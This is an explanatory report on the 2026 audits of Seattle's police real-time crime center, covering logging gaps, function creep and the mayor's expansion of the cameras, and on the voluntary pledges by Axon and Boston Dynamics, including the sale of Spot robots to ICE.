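Seattle police opened their real-time crime center in 2025. Staff can watch more than 500 cameras belonging to the police, the city's transportation department and private businesses (Barnett 2026, *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*). Owners of about 900 more private cameras have agreed to share footage on request. The center uses Fusus, software from Axon, the maker of Tasers. Police are not allowed to use face recognition, but the software can search video for descriptions such as "red shirt", according to GeekWire's *It's a game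 changer*. A police robot's camera could be connected to a center like this.

Supporters of the center cite its oversight. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, said that three accountability bodies and limits on data storage gave Seattle some of the country's strongest safeguards, according to Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025).

Under Seattle's surveillance ordinance, the Inspector General reviews police technology each year, and the City Auditor reviews other departments' technology. Both reviews cover a tool's use, data sharing, data security, costs, complaints about it and its effect on civil liberties. In March 2026 Mayor Katie Wilson also hired the Policing Project at New York University for about $500,000.

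| Reviewer | What it could inspect | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| City Auditor | The transportation department's traffic cameras | Police technology |
| Inspector General | Police cameras, plate readers and crime center software, including activity logs for 2025 | Other departments' technology |
| Policing Project | The rules for the crime center, police cameras and traffic cameras | Plate readers, cybersecurity and whether the cameras reduce crime |

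### Logs without reasons

Police had assured residents that the center's systems log all activity. City of Seattle's *Public Space Cameras (CCTV)* reports that only 29 people can use Fusus, each with an account that tracks what they do. The Inspector General's report, published on September 30, 2026, found these controls inadequate. Police policy bans proactive surveillance, but staff could open any camera without entering a case number or dispatch record. The police therefore had no way to "prevent, control or audit improper use", according to the passages quoted in Through the Static's *OIG analysis of Seattle’s surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails* (2026).

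The Inspector General also read the 2025 activity logs and found no sign that the center's staff had shared data improperly. The logs were good evidence of this because they recorded who handled the data, but they could not show whether an analyst had opened a camera to follow a robbery suspect or to watch a protest. The office told police to start requiring a case number or reason by October 16.

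The Inspector General concluded that police and city leaders had not sufficiently considered the private cameras when they wrote and approved the center's impact reports. Police have until March 2027 to adopt criteria for the private cameras, including where they can be used. The review also found five places where cameras could see into private areas, such as through apartment and hotel windows.

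### Traffic cameras in the police network

The City Auditor's review, released at about the same time, found that the crime center had been streaming some traffic cameras without authorization and that federal agencies had access to traffic camera data, according to Sundberg's *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Seattle's council voted 7–2 in September 2025 to add traffic cameras to the center. Judged by the four facts, that was an open expansion. Streaming video from cameras that lacked the necessary approval looks more like function creep, unless someone connected the wrong cameras by mistake. San Diego's police began using streetlight cameras without any vote, so Seattle's departure from approved use was smaller.

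The finding about federal access and the Inspector General's clean result on sharing can both be right, because the Inspector General checked the logs of police software, while the traffic cameras belong to another department with its own system. The cameras' live pictures are also on a public website, so federal access matters most if it let agents do more than watch.

Missing records can make those cameras hard to audit. An earlier review for the City Auditor, Bland and Thakorlal's *2024 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (2025), found that the transportation department had no access logs for January to July 2024. Managers blamed a software upgrade. State rules required the department to keep the logs for six years. The Auditor had raised a similar problem in 2021, and the department then adopted a schedule for keeping logs but did not follow it.

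The same review did catch a change that nobody had sent to the council. The department had been testing AI software on its camera feeds for traffic studies since 2022. The Auditor judged this a "material change" that needed a new vote, and the department agreed. Under the ordinance, the city's technology staff apply the same test to police robots before a purchase, and an auditor who applies it again afterwards can catch what they missed.

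Problems found in an audit still have to be fixed. By December 2025, three months after the review, the department had carried out two of the review's eight recommendations, according to the Seattle Office of City Auditor's *Status Report on Implementation of City Auditor Recommendations as of December 2025*. Both concerned posting the current impact report on the city's website. The recommendations on missing logs and on council approval for the AI software were still pending.

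City staff can also end an audit by reclassifying the equipment. In September 2024 the technology department decided that certain tools used by the fire department and the city's electric utility were not surveillance technologies. The Auditor stopped reviewing them and closed its earlier recommendations.

### The Policing Project's audit

The Policing Project published its audit on November 9, 2026, with 19 recommendations. One finding is a clear case of function creep. The center's official policy limits it to helping with "serious and violent" crimes, but the auditors found that police interpreted the phrase to include "misdemeanors of all kinds", Barnett reports. The council did not vote for this change, and the written policy still gives the narrower purpose. The auditors found the change by comparing the policy with police practice, which they could not have done from the software's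 logs alone.

Other safeguards were only habits. Police said they deleted footage after five days unless they needed it for an investigation, but without a written rule they could extend that to 30 days at any time. They kept footage used as evidence indefinitely, even after they no longer needed it for a case. The auditors wanted a binding five-day rule and deletion of old evidence, partly because federal agents cannot subpoena footage that no longer exists.

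The auditors also found AI searches that the system did not log, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026). Unlogged searches could hide a change of purpose. An analyst who searches hours of video for people in a certain kind of clothing may see hundreds of strangers, and without a log entry no reviewer would know about the search. The searches can also be inaccurate. Police told the auditors that a test search for a person in gray clothes had returned a pigeon.

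The most contested recommendation was to require a warrant whenever police use the cameras to trace someone's past movements. Without a warrant, police could still check cameras at a crime scene or follow a suspect while a danger continued. Max Isaacs, the group's director of technology law and policy, called the proposal "a hard pill" for police to swallow but said it would not impede investigations, because officers with good grounds could get a judge's approval. That is probably too optimistic, since applying for a warrant takes time and detectives may not yet have enough evidence early in an investigation. But a warrant application requires police to record why they want to search, and someone outside the department reads it before they do. The requirement would not confine the center to serious crimes, since police can seek warrants for minor ones.

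Gaitán (2026) reports in *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools* that the auditors also proposed a public dashboard showing how police use the system. If the dashboard separated uses by type of offense, residents could see whether misdemeanors made up a growing share.

The Policing Project favors regulating police technology over banning it, as Sundberg noted before the audit came out. *Regulating Police Robots*, which the project's founder, Barry Friedman, wrote with Isaacs and a third author, takes the same approach. The audit took no position on whether Seattle should keep or expand the center, so it could not have resolved the objections of residents who wanted the cameras removed.

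The group also had connections to people it was reviewing. Seattle's police chief, Shon Barnes, sat on its advisory board until March 2026, when he resigned to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to PubliCola's *What Is the NYU Policing Project* (2026). Axon had paid for some of the group's work between 2019 and 2022. Given the audit's criticisms, these connections seem unlikely to have softened it much. The group had also criticized police before, when it found that Baltimore police were keeping aerial images more or less indefinitely instead of deleting them after 45 days as required.

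The audit did not test whether the cameras work, which Friedman said was a job for social scientists. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania are studying that question. Police say officers and detectives are three times as likely to make an arrest when the center helps. They also say it assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and helped close ten. The auditors called the evidence "thin" because police count any action by an analyst as help, even checking a camera that showed nothing useful. Analysts may also be more likely to join cases that already have good leads.

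### The mayor goes ahead

On November 10, the day after the audit appeared, Wilson announced that the city would go ahead with new cameras in Capitol Hill and the Central District. The city would also use cameras near the stadiums that it had already installed but had turned on only during the World Cup. She had campaigned against surveillance and paused the expansion in March.

*Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that Wilson said she had paused the expansion to ask hard questions about data security and civil liberties, and now saw "an important and responsible role" for the center. She added that Seattle still had fewer cameras than many American cities. *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle* (Barnett, 2026) quotes her goal of a city safe from gun violence and also "safe from authoritarianism from the federal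 government". Civil rights groups called her decision to expand surveillance a betrayal of her campaign promises.

Wilson attached some of the audit's recommendations to the expansion, but the timing weakens them. The city planned to spend several months working through the recommendations, including those on how long police may keep video and who may see it, according to KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026), while the expansion was to begin immediately. The auditors' chief of staff, Katie Kinsey, had said that if the center kept operating, it should follow the new rules.

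Kinsey was fairly hopeful that the city would adopt many of the audit's recommendations, because the mayor's office had asked for the audit and the group had spent eight months consulting people inside and outside the city. The transportation department's record is less encouraging. While the cameras were paused, the city had a strong reason to finish the rules quickly, and Wilson removed much of that reason by starting the expansion first. She could have waited to turn on each neighborhood's cameras until the police manual included the five-day rule, the logging of AI searches and a definition of "serious" crime.

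### Axon's promises and its ethics board

One of Seattle's informal safeguards is Axon's promise to leave new surveillance features off by default. Neither city law nor the police manual requires this. The promise guards against creep through new software because somebody has to choose to turn a feature on. But if a police manager makes that choice, the council may never hear about it.

Axon also had an outside ethics board, staffed by the Policing Project, to advise it on AI. In 2022 the company announced plans for drones armed with Tasers to respond to school shootings. Friedman and eight other members resigned from the board, and the Policing Project gave up its role.

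Axon halted the project that year, but the drones had also alarmed many people outside the board, so it is hard to know how much the resignations contributed. They did make public a disagreement that might otherwise have stayed inside the company. But board members can resign in protest only once, and after nine left, Axon had fewer critics who saw its plans early.

### What Boston Dynamics has promised

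In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses, when possible, to avoid weaponization. The pledge is voluntary and covers only the companies that signed it.

The company's terms for customers go further. According to a 2026 letter to employees from its interim chief executive, Amanda McMaster, they prohibit customers from trying to weaponize the robots or using them for harm or intimidation.

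The ban on weapons is easier to check than the ban on intimidation. Anyone can see whether a robot carries a gun, but the manufacturer can't tell by inspecting an unarmed robot whether police used it to frighten people. That depends on where and why they sent it and who was there. Boston Dynamics has also supported a Massachusetts bill against armed robots, which would let the state punish what the company can only forbid by contract.

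### The sale to ICE

ICE wrote in its August 2026 purchase notice that it wanted Spot robots for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" in places that might endanger its staff (Cox, 2026, *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots*). It did not intend to seek competing bids and planned to use a simplified procedure for off-the-shelf goods (Popa, 2026, *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs*).

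ICE signed a contract in September for four Spot robots at about $1.3 million, or $325,000 each. They come through Radeco, a Connecticut company that modifies Spots. Seattle's bomb squad also bought Radeco's version. Each robot has an arm, a thermal camera and explosives sensors. ICE says the main user will be its criminal investigations branch, rather than the branch that detains and deports people. Planned work includes searching tunnels under the border with Mexico, according to Terpstra (2026), in *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*.

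Nearly 300 of the 1,400 or more employees at Boston Dynamics signed a petition asking the company to cancel the sale, according to International Business Times' *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot* (2026). Nearly half signed anonymously. The signers wrote that they could not be proud of work used by an agency that brutalizes civilians. McMaster replied that the company stood by its decision, pointed to the terms of use and asked employees to accept the sale even if they disagreed. A spokesperson denied that the robots would support detentions or deportations. By late October a permanent chief executive had replaced McMaster, and the sale was going ahead.

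The sale does not test the 2022 pledge, because the robots are unarmed. It also does not break the terms of use, which restrict how customers behave but do not exclude any customer. The employees mainly objected to ICE itself, and neither promise addresses that objection.

The sale will test the ban on harm and intimidation only once ICE uses the robots near people. Inspecting an empty tunnel would not raise a problem under the ban. Sending a robot into a home where a family was hiding from immigration agents might violate it, although the company could argue that the robot was only checking for danger. It is also unclear when an unsettling robot becomes an intimidating one. New York's mayor's office called Spot "creepy" in 2021, even though the robot was unarmed.

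The company's statement about deportations can also be tested, but it is a prediction about what ICE will do, and ICE has described its use of the robots more broadly. Its purchase notice covers hazard assessment in "dangerous, confined, unstable, or difficult-to-access areas", which could describe a house as well as a tunnel. The agency also said its criminal investigators would be the "primary" users, which does not rule out others. If deportation officers began borrowing the robots for house searches, ICE could say this fit the notice, even though it would contradict the company's statement.

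Boston Dynamics could make its terms easier to enforce by requiring police customers to report the date, place and reason for every use, much as Los Angeles requires of its own police. Without such reports, the company would probably learn of a violation from a journalist or a lawsuit.
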